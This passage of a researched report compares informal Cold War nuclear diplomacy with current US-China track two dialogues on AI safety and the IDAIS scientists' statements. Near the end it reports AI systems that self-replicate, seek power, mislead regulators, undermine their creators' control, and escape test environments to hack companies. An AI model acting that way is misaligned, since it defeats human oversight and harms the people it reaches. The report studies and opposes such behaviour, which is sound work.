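| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
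| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Nobody has established exactly what the Americans said. Dean may have been careless, or Kuznetsov may have heard what he hoped to hear. Khrushchev read American statements generously. In the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (1962), Kennedy reads aloud a passage in which Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's supposed agreement to a moratorium on underground tests. "We had never agreed to that, at all," said Charles Bohlen, one of Kennedy's advisers on the Soviet Union.

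Wiesner's own views suggest another explanation. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said that the exact number of inspections "really didn't matter" and that five would have been a good compromise. He thought most of those involved never expected to carry out a single inspection. An adviser who believed this could easily have encouraged a Soviet contact to offer two or three as an opening bid, and the contact could easily have reported home that the Americans would settle for that.

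### What the misunderstanding cost

Khrushchev had to persuade his colleagues to accept any inspections, and he did so believing that this would settle the matter. Zhukov told Cousins that Soviet leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. He added that Khrushchev's policy of seeking agreements with the West would have to change if it produced no results. According to Wiesner, Khrushchev later told an American reporter that he had not dared to go back to the Politburo to ask for more inspections, because its members would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool.

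Khrushchev gave way on the stations, agreeing in January 1963 to move two of them. But he treated two or three inspections as his final concession, while the Americans treated eight to ten as a bargaining position. The stations also raised some suspicion. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the three American sites the Soviets proposed for black boxes were near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River, all centres of American nuclear weapons work.

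By April the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections. In a joint letter printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve". They also described a disagreement over what to negotiate first. Khrushchev wanted to start with the quota and thought that the rest would follow easily, while they wanted to start with how inspections would work. The department instructed the ambassador in Moscow to say, if the question arose, that the United States had never meant to suggest two to four inspections.

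The misunderstanding was not the only reason the comprehensive ban failed. The Soviets had offered three inspections in 1960, so they might have gone no higher in any case. The American side was also less prepared than its firmness about the quota implied. Wiesner complained in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12* that the government had no clear position on many of the treaty's other important issues. Senators had also warned Kennedy that they might reject a treaty with too few inspections. Wiesner mostly blamed domestic pressure, which he thought had kept both leaders from searching widely for an agreement. The private conversations made this worse, because they led Khrushchev to use his political capital on an offer that Kennedy could not accept.

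In July the three governments agreed to a partial test ban instead. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed no black boxes or inspections because it did not cover underground tests. It greatly reduced fallout, but Wiesner recalled that Kennedy was sad to have done nothing to stop the arms race. The nuclear powers continued testing underground for the next three decades, at a rate of about one explosion a week.

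### The monitors of 1986

In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him, while governments were still arguing over how to monitor underground tests. President Reagan declined. His officials gave several reasons, including that the United States needed to keep its warheads reliable and that it could not verify a ban.

To answer that last objection, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to set up three seismic stations near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and three near the American one in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, a physicist, led the work for the NRDC. His main partner was Yevgeny Velikhov, the academy's vice-president, who was also a scientific adviser to Gorbachev and had direct access to him. The Soviet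 side was therefore less private than the NRDC, which had often sued the American government.

American seismologists had the first station running at Karkaralinsk in July, roughly 200 kilometres from the test site, and two more followed at Bayanaul and Karasu. The instruments showed that the region's hard rock carried seismic waves, including high-frequency ones, over long distances with little loss. Background noise was also low, which made small explosions easier to detect. In 1987 the scientists set off conventional explosions of 10 and 20 tons to test their instruments.

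The project also showed that a Soviet government would let Americans operate equipment close to one of its most secret sites. That was probably its more important result, because American officials had long assumed that Moscow would refuse. But the United States continued its own nuclear tests, and Gorbachev resumed Soviet testing in February 1987. The Soviets then required the Americans to switch off the stations during each nuclear test, so the stations could not record the explosions they would have had to detect under a treaty.

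Reagan's government let the project continue but did not adopt its conclusions. Officials argued, correctly, that a few stations around one known site could not show what was happening elsewhere in a very large country. They also made difficulties over visas for the Soviet scientists due to work in Nevada. The project was more welcome in Congress. The House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop paying for all but the smallest tests, on condition that the Soviets did the same and accepted monitoring. House leaders dropped the measure in October to avoid weakening Reagan's negotiating position just before he met Gorbachev at Reykjavik.

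The administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into the ground beside a bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. This gives the size of an explosion both sides already know about, so it suited a limit on large tests much better than a ban on all tests. In 1988 each government let the other measure one of its tests this way. Two years later they ratified a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, with new rules for measuring them.

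It is hard to say whether the NRDC influenced any of this. The scientists may have made the official experiments of 1988 easier to arrange by making on-site monitoring look normal. But Gorbachev was accepting intrusive inspections in the medium-range missile talks at the same time, so he may have needed no example. The project provided good evidence for a comprehensive ban to a government that did not want one. States did not sign such a ban until 1996, after the Cold War, and it has never entered into force.

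### Carter in Pyongyang, 1994

Jimmy Carter dealt with a North Korean leader who could commit his state on the spot and a White House that badly needed an alternative to confrontation. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made in earlier years. Reprocessing the rods, which means chemically separating out their plutonium, would have yielded enough for several bombs. President Clinton's government was seeking United Nations sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, and was considering sending more troops to South Korea.

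Carter had an old invitation from Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader. Clinton let him go and had officials brief him, but gave him no authority to negotiate, so Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 as a private citizen.

On 16 June Kim told Carter that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme while it held new talks with the United States, and that international inspectors could stay at Yongbyon. Kim also wanted help in obtaining light-water reactors, which are less suited to making plutonium for weapons. Carter called the White House, where Clinton and his senior advisers were discussing the reinforcements, and said he was about to describe the offer on CNN, which he then did. The next day, on camera, he told Kim that the United States had stopped pursuing sanctions. This was untrue, and the White House had to correct him.

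The advisers decided to answer Kim's offer with a stricter definition of "freeze". North Korea would have to agree not to refuel the reactor or reprocess the rods it had already removed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed both activities under inspection, so the White House was asking for more than the treaty required. Carter objected to the new conditions because he had not discussed them with Kim in those terms. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, put them in a letter to his North Korean counterpart, Kang Sok Ju. Kang accepted them in writing, and on 22 June Clinton announced that official talks would resume.

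The talks opened in Geneva on 8 July, the day Kim died. His son, Kim Jong Il, kept to the arrangement, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

| Subject | What Kim offered Carter | What the White House specified | What the Agreed Framework provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | A freeze during talks | No new fuel | A freeze on the reactor and related plants, which North Korea would later dismantle |
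| Spent fuel | No separate promise | No reprocessing | Safe storage, then disposal without reprocessing in North Korea |
| Inspectors | They could stay | They had to stay | They would monitor the freeze |
| New reactors | A request for light-water reactors | A subject for the talks | Two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 |

The United States also promised heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first of the new reactors was ready. The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, but collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb.

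Carter's publicity gave him leverage that Nitze never had. Once Carter had announced Kim's offer on television, Clinton would have found it very hard to keep preparing for sanctions. Some of Clinton's advisers resented this, with reason, since a private citizen had narrowed the president's choices. But Carter could not have forced the stricter conditions on North Korea or promised it reactors and oil, so officials still had to write the terms that mattered most. Kim may also have already been looking for a way out of the crisis, and might have made the same offer to somebody else.

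### Why the record flatters informal talks

Counting such cases would not give a success rate for informal talks. People who took part in a useful conversation have good reason to write about it, and a government that signs a treaty keeps the papers. Informal talks are possible because they are deniable, but this also makes them hard to study. When one leads nowhere, there may be no minutes or leaks, and the participants may not want to recall it.

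Participants' own claims add to the problem. The Pugwash Newsletter (1964) expressed "little doubt" that discussions at its conferences had inspired a disarmament proposal that the Soviet foreign minister made at the United Nations. That may be so, but similar ideas can also have a common source. British Pugwash writes that the conferences "have been widely credited" with laying foundations for several major treaties, including the 1963 test ban. The conferences did keep scientists talking, and both leaders took the black box seriously, but the treaty the governments signed did not include black boxes.

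Historians also record failures if they are dramatic enough. The walk in the woods became famous through a dismissal and a newspaper report. The missing cases are more likely to be the dull ones, in which experts met several times, sent a memo to a ministry and never got an answer. In every case described here, the terms reached a president or his senior advisers, which most private proposals probably never do. A fairer test would list dialogues as they began and follow each one, whether or not anything came of it. Without such a list, these cases can show how private terms succeed or fail, but not how often each happens.

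### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

People who study AI policy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from this comparison. Hatz found that the works consistently acknowledge large differences between the two technologies, but she argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also help identify what will not work, and the differences may be the most instructive part for that purpose.

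Some of the lessons above depend very little on the technology. Kuznetsov and Dean could have misunderstood each other over any number, and a White House can tighten the definition of a "freeze" as easily for software as for a reactor. Other lessons depend on who controls the technology. The governments that banned nuclear tests in 1963 owned the bombs, and Kim could order his engineers to stop. Hatz lists the leading role of private companies in AI among the main differences. If American and Chinese experts agree on a limit for AI training, the US government must also find a way to make companies observe it.

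AI is also much harder to count than nuclear tests or fuel rods. In 1962 the two sides disagreed on how many tremors to inspect, but they agreed on what a nuclear explosion was, and seismometers could detect one from far away. Inspectors at Yongbyon had physical fuel rods to examine. Much of what matters in AI is software, which changes quickly and which its developer can copy. Some researchers in Hatz's review would therefore monitor the advanced chips that train large models. One of them, Baker, thinks this could reduce verification to a problem about as hard as those nuclear inspectors have already solved. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, because chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to find than uranium, and because controlling chips may no longer contain a trained model once somebody has released it.

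Even where an instrument exists, sharing it takes trust. Ding, another author in the review, concludes from the history of American nuclear safety assistance to the Soviet Union, Russia and China that more complex safety technologies require closer cooperation and more trust. Sharing a method for testing an advanced model may carry the disclosure risks that Guest and Williams describe, whereas seismometers were fairly safe to share.

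The pace of change in AI is another difficulty. A seismic station designed in 1962 would still have been recording the right thing in 1986, because an underground explosion shakes the ground in much the same way whatever the bomb's design. By contrast, a limit on AI capabilities could be out of date before two governments had finished reviewing it. Hatz sees a similar difficulty for researchers, since the part of nuclear history that best fits AI may change faster than they can study it.

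## Who holds unofficial talks on AI safety, and how do they reach a text?

Chinese and Western experts held eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues devoted to AI between 2022 and May 2024, and several series have met since. Some try to write a text that both delegations will accept, while others publish nothing so that participants can speak more freely.

### The main dialogues

The best documented talks are between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They began in October 2019, more than four years before the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI. By June 2026 there had been 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, heads the American delegation, as Xu (2025) reported in China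 Daily.

The Safe AI Forum hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists. The forum started inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists among the participants Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. At the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Beijing, scientists agreed on limits for AI development and took them to Chinese officials.

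The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, addresses AI through dialogues on related subjects. It holds one on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund and another on strategic security with the China Foundation for International & Strategic Studies.

Officials take part in the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, which began in 2023 and held its third meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), citing the Chinese state broadcaster, lists government agencies, local authorities and think tanks on the Chinese side. The US participants included the Asia Society. The meeting covered trade and political trust as well as AI, so it was much less specialised than the Brookings-Tsinghua rounds.

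CISS also talks to Europeans. It held four meetings on AI and international security with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, and then published *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026).

| Dialogue | Who takes part | Meetings | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings and Tsinghua CISS | Experts on national security and technology, some of them former officials | 14 rounds from October 2019 to February 2026 | Definitions of AI terms and interim reports |
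| IDAIS | Leading AI scientists, sometimes joined by policy experts | Five sessions since October 2023 | Statements that participants sign |
| National Committee and China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry | Eighth round in October 2025 | A consensus text |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Chinese officials, think tanks and American non-officials | Third meeting in August 2026 | Proposals for cooperation |
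| CISS and Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | Chinese and European experts | Four meetings in 2024 and 2025 | A summary of outcomes |

### Choosing people and setting rules

Organisers first have to decide whom to invite, which is difficult because the people who understand the most advanced AI models seldom make policy. Xiao (2026), the deputy director of CISS, calls this the "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao writes that much of the knowledge is in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the power to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the same gap in both China and the United States, and adds that the officials with authority often lack the skills to evaluate these models.

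A delegation needs some members who know the technology and some whom officials will listen to. Former officials are useful because they know whom to contact in government. One who took part in the Thailand talks of May 2024 told DefenseScoop that people like him could see their old colleagues and "debrief over a beer". At the 2024 IDAIS session in Venice, scientists worked on a statement during the first half, and policy experts and former heads of state then joined to hear it, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

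The most detailed advice for organisers comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Its paper *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on track two handbooks and on earlier meetings of scientists, chiefly the Pugwash conferences. It also draws on the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, where biologists discussed safety rules for altering DNA. Guest, Aird and Heide acknowledged that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues, though Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

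One recommendation for organisers is to pick people who will engage constructively, and to bring some of them back each time so that they come to trust one another. Another is to make sure participants understand how little influence some of the others have. Otherwise, a Chinese scientist who hears an American colleague call for caution may feel deceived when the colleague's company does the opposite.

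Who funds the talks and where they are held also affect trust. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because Cyrus Eaton, who provided much of its funding, had a reputation as a communist sympathiser. Brookings and CISS avoided government funding for their dialogue. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, paid for it, and the delegations met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

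Most organisers then need a confidentiality rule. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule protects speakers, and it can protect an idea that people at home would reject if they knew which side had suggested it.

They are less sure whether organisers should keep the list of participants secret. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending, but it means participants get no public credit and can make a meeting look conspiratorial. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. IAPS assumes that governments will know who attended either way.

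### Agreeing on words

The two sides next have to find out whether they mean the same thing by the same terms. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who joined track two talks on military AI around 2020, told DefenseScoop that the delegations had different definitions of lethal autonomous weapons and were "talking past each other". The Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said something that translates as "platform". The two sides did not grasp how much their definitions differed until they put them in writing.

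Brookings and CISS have put a good deal of effort into this problem. They published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Li, a recent international relations graduate, writes in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that the glossary gives American and Chinese definitions in parallel. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, the Chinese version of the June 2026 CISS report, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that each side has issued three reports on terminology.

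Parallel definitions make drafting in two languages easier. A single definition would need wording that both delegations could defend at home, and a translation that neither thought was slanted. With two definitions side by side, each delegation can keep its own and readers can see where they differ. But the differences remain, and somebody has to settle them if governments want to use the term in an agreement.

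Delegations can spend months clarifying a single term, such as "loss of control." Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that the Chinese and U.S. delegations worked on the term in Dubai in November 2025, with more than 30 members taking part. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they were still clarifying it three months later in Munich, with more than 40 members present. The delay is understandable, because a promise to prevent loss of control would commit the two sides to very different things if one meant any AI system that malfunctions and the other meant only a system that nobody can shut down.

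### Running scenarios

A scenario tests whether people who agree on a principle also agree on what to do. In Dubai, the Brookings and CISS experts discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers by taking specific cases and asking what measures each would require. This can expose a disagreement that a list of tiers would hide, because two people may both call a risk "severe" while only one thinks a government should step in.

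American participants in the Thailand series give the fullest account of a scenario. In one exercise, a fault in the algorithm causes a weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. The country that owns the weapon did not mean to attack. The organisers called the countries Green-Land and Blue-Land so that nobody had to defend the United States or China.

The players soon saw that nobody would believe this. In a tense relationship, the other side would assume the attack was deliberate, and the owner could prove otherwise only if it had already done extensive work on safety standards and openness. The former official thought this had been "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now accepted that they needed more detail. No Chinese account of the exercise is available to confirm that.

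The exercise led the experts to write about two practical matters, standards for testing military AI and who would investigate an accident. China and the United States would probably not let each other's investigators in, so the experts wanted common standards for each country's own investigation. These would include an assurance that the country would not use the weapon again until it had fixed the fault.

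Detail can also cause offence. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. The Americans asked whether he would really accept a 25% chance of an accident, and he replied by asking what that would cost: "One dead American?" The American who told the story was not sure the official was joking.

China-US Focus also favours practice over principles, and describes simulations as an especially valuable part of past exchanges. Simulations probably work best for military accidents, where the participants know roughly what a crisis would look like. It is harder to write a realistic scenario for a kind of AI failure that has never happened.

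### Drafting, publishing and briefing

Once the experts understand where they differ, they can try to draft a text. Guest and colleagues suggest breaking a deadlocked meeting into smaller working groups, which may find a position everyone can share. They also recommend starting with technical questions, which tend to have clearer answers than political ones.

Some dialogues produce a text much faster than others. The scientists in Venice produced a statement at a single event. The group that met in Thailand worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons in about 2020, then moved on to testing, and was only expecting to finalise its testing standards in May 2024. Scientists who share a professional background and sign for themselves have less to settle than former officials writing standards that two armed forces might have to follow.

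The organisers must then decide what to make public. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations held its October 2025 digital economy round off the record, so individual arguments stay private. But the round ended with the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which records what the group agreed on and names the members of both delegations.

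IAPS also sees a benefit in publishing an account of the meeting. A developer or government may do less on safety because it expects its rival to do nothing. If experts from both countries publicly state the same concern, each side has some evidence that the other takes the problem seriously, though this evidence is weak when the signatories do not control any AI development.

The last step is to brief governments, but this works better if it starts before the meeting. The American group that went to Thailand met beforehand with Pentagon officials responsible for policy and emerging technology, and planned to report back to them afterwards. The officials could then tell the group what they hoped to learn, and would hear of any proposal before it was finished. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations reports in *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with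 Senior Chinese Officials* that its delegation also met senior officials in China around the time of its security dialogue.

It is hard to tell how much of this reaches policy. Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, has said that many governments, including China's, used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He said this in an announcement of an IDAIS statement and named no specific rule. Li considers the definitions in the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary more precise than any the US government has produced, but found no mechanism for passing them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that develops American technical standards.

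### Stalls and sudden progress

Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue throughout its seven years, told Brookings that progress had been "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become much more productive. He did not say which meetings were which, so it is difficult to test what made the difference.

R. David Edelman, his colleague in the dialogue, blamed the stalls on the wider relationship between the two governments. Each distrusts the other on AI, and disputes over other issues can affect the talks. He thinks the dialogue has kept going because both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

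A new shared worry may also explain some of the jumps in progress. Edelman was struck to hear people in Beijing concede that the technology was moving faster than their government could. Shanahan noticed a similar change, telling KPBS that Chinese participants now acknowledged being behind in some areas but thought AI "too important not to have these dialogues". If he is right, organisers cannot schedule progress, but they can keep a group together so that its members already know each other when both sides become worried enough to make a deal.

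Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, agrees that the main obstacles are political. Experts already discuss many of the technical issues, she writes, but Chinese and American researchers have fewer opportunities to meet directly. She wants them to be able to talk, online or in third countries, without putting their future travel or their institutions at risk.

### With a text or without one

A group that intends to sign a text has to resolve ambiguities that people can ignore in conversation. It also leaves a document that busy officials can read and later participants can improve. But signatories have to defend the wording at home, so they may avoid the most useful subjects or settle on vague language.

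Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, took part in several discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She told KPBS that they were "very substantive", and that people could be more candid partly because they did not have to reach a public consensus. What they learned was probably still useful to officials, but each person took home a separate recollection. Separate recollections can cause problems when somebody wants to act on them, as the 1962 dispute over test-ban inspections showed.

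A meeting can also help prepare a text without trying to write one. In April 2026 Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American specialists with no official role, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control of AI. They spoke at two conferences, but had some of their most substantive conversations in side meetings, in hallways and over meals. According to their account, *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), they looked for common ground and tested frameworks, including a method borrowed from intelligence work for spotting early warning signs of loss of control. They came back convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but published no terms that their Chinese counterparts had accepted.

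Brookings and CISS combine the two approaches by holding private discussions and publishing their definitions side by side, so they do not have to force an agreement. This seems sensible while the subject is still changing, but a government that wants terms it can adopt will need something closer to the National Committee's consensus text.

### Do the participants speak for anyone?

Sceptics complain that people outside government cannot say what their governments will accept. Edelman agrees that they cannot, and does not think track two talks can ever claim better access than official talks. He compares track two to a United Nations group on cybersecurity that he took part in for years. Experts there tried to anticipate where policy was heading, and governments were just as free to ignore them.

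This is a good defence of exploring ideas, but it does not help a group whose ideas nobody in government wants. Li thinks the American participants in these dialogues and the analysts who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly work in separate professional circles. The participants tend to treat safety as a shared problem, while the analysts focus on keeping the United States ahead. A proposal can therefore satisfy every American participant and still have few supporters in Washington.

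Talks may damage the standing of the people who attend. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see the talks as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, or that participants' colleagues may accuse them of helping an adversary. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided dealing with Pugwash for fear of such accusations. IAPS recommends also inviting people from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private negotiation between rivals. Guest and Williams record a separate complaint from some American policymakers that China demands concessions just for agreeing to talk.

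People often worry that Chinese participants represent their government too closely. IAPS expects them to have closer official ties on average than the Americans, which may limit what they can say. Some may need approval to attend or to sign. Singer writes about the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include bodies with direct government ties, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell a personal opinion from an official line.

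But a participant who is close to the government can explain its thinking and take ideas back to it. Soviet scientists at Pugwash had closer official ties than the Americans, and the meetings still had value. Li suggests that the US government treat these dialogues as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking. That works only if listeners remember that an official line may be what the Chinese government wants Americans to hear.

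### Could the talks spread dangerous knowledge?

Guest and Williams warn that people could leak technical know-how or information about how advanced a country is. Some might do so deliberately to build trust. Others might do so by accident, for example while discussing which research areas their companies are funding.

Safety research makes this harder to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly, makes the model both easier to steer and more useful. Research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

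Organisers can reduce the risk by banning technical specifics and choosing people who will respect the ban. They can also pick methods that add little to a model's abilities, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally. Guest and Williams acknowledge that this caution rules out detailed exchanges that might have prevented accidents.

The analysis does not cover spying at the meetings. The former official in the Thailand talks assumed that somebody in every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would get the Americans' message to the Chinese government faster. That reasoning holds for points the Americans had come to make, but not if someone says more than they intended.

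### Could they give a false picture of agreement?

IAPS advises organisers to invite people who want to cooperate. This makes for a better meeting, but the participants are likely to agree more easily than their countries would. In 1962, Khrushchev mistakenly took the scientists' support for the black box as a sign that the two governments could soon settle the matter.

Sacks left her discussions in China believing that the two countries had a lot in common on AI, including a sense of shared vulnerability. But the same KPBS report found that the two sides tended to have different concerns. Americans worried about cyberattacks and loss of control, while China worried about the stability of its regime and making its own hardware.

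Scenarios and parallel definitions are the best protection against false agreement, because they expose disagreements. A short joint statement protects less, since it shows readers only what everyone could accept. A more honest account would also list what the group failed to settle, but organisers may reasonably fear that this would embarrass participants or discourage them from coming back.

### Less interest from Washington

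In September 2026 some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engaged less with track two talks than its predecessors had, and that this made their work harder. KPBS did not name them or give examples. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in talks on economics, called the lack of leadership "a vacuum" that unofficial talks could not fill.

The meetings have continued. Brookings and CISS held two rounds within three months in the winter of 2025–26, and Li thinks dialogues like theirs survived the political freeze because private foundations pay for them. The freeze is more likely to do damage afterwards, when experts return home and find fewer officials interested in what they learned, a problem that private money cannot fix.

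Some groups now hope to follow the example of Trump and Xi. Sarah Beran, the incoming president of the National Committee, said before the Washington summit that her organisation was planning its next meeting and wanted to use whatever the two leaders said jointly about AI to start the discussion.

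## Which AI safety terms have both sides been able to accept?

Americans and Chinese outside government have endorsed two main kinds of text on AI safety. American and Chinese scientists in the IDAIS series have signed five statements with Europeans and Canadians since 2023. Participants in the digital economy dialogue produced their Consensus Agreement in October 2025, with recommendations for the two governments.

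Other groups do not claim full agreement. INHR and CNAS, which ran a three-sided dialogue, published recommendations on AI and biotechnology but warned that not every participant necessarily agreed with them.

### Five statements by scientists

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that helped to hold the meeting, published the statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The scientists wanted governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and make developers undergo independent audits. The rules would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed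 a red line, and of all its copies, but the scientists did not say where any of the red lines lay.

Nineteen people signed the statement, four of whom held posts at Chinese institutions. In the English version, the scientists believed that AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, whereas in the Chinese version they believed that it will.

The second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, filled in the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

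- No system should have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should have the ability to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
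- No system should have the ability to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

This is the most specific list that Chinese and Western experts have signed together, but it depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which two regulators could apply very differently. Three of the five lines also forbid an ability, whether or not the system ever uses it. That is a sensible precaution, but a developer can then cross a line without anything visible happening. On a strict reading, some developers have probably crossed the cyberattack line already. In September 2026, Kimmel mentioned AI agents that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, though whether the losses were "serious" is a matter of judgement.

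The scientists in Beijing also suggested how to enforce the lines. Governments would register large training runs as well as finished models, and a country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The burden would be on developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. As at Ditchley, the scientists wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

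The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* now included people who build the models, among them Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed this statement and the next two.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists discussed what governments should do if prevention failed. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and drawing up contingency plans. An international body would bring the authorities together.

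The Venice meeting also added an early-warning threshold some way before a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model passed it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued.

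The third Venice proposal was for research into verification. The scientists mentioned independent audits, software that records what a system has done, and devices built into AI chips. They were careful not to overstate what these could do at the time, and thought states would first use them to check developers and might "in the future" use them to check each other. The signatories included the chief scientist of Zhipu AI and Sam Bowman, a researcher from the American developer Anthropic.

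At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They had previously described loss of control mainly as a future danger. Their statement made three requests, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) summarises as safety assurance from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, thought that much of this repeated earlier statements.

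One important change, though, was that the Shanghai red lines concern behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system must never take. Inspectors are more likely to agree on whether a system did something than on whether it could. But such a rule is triggered only when the system misbehaves, which may be too late in the worst cases, so Venice's early-warning thresholds would still be useful.

Two staff members at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute that evaluates models and helps to write standards, signed in Shanghai, as did Bowman and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the meeting, had drawn up its own red lines and warning signs with Concordia AI, covering self-replication, cyberattacks and deception among other risks. It tested 18 large models against them. At least some Chinese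 and Western scientists therefore want to test for the same risks, even if they have not agreed on what result counts as a pass.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a longer statement on a narrower subject. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives both versions of it. The scientists predicted that within a year non-state actors with very few resources would acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states, and that biological misuse was "not far behind". They asked states to recognise this as a common threat and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination. The leading names in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) are the four scientists who started the series: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang.

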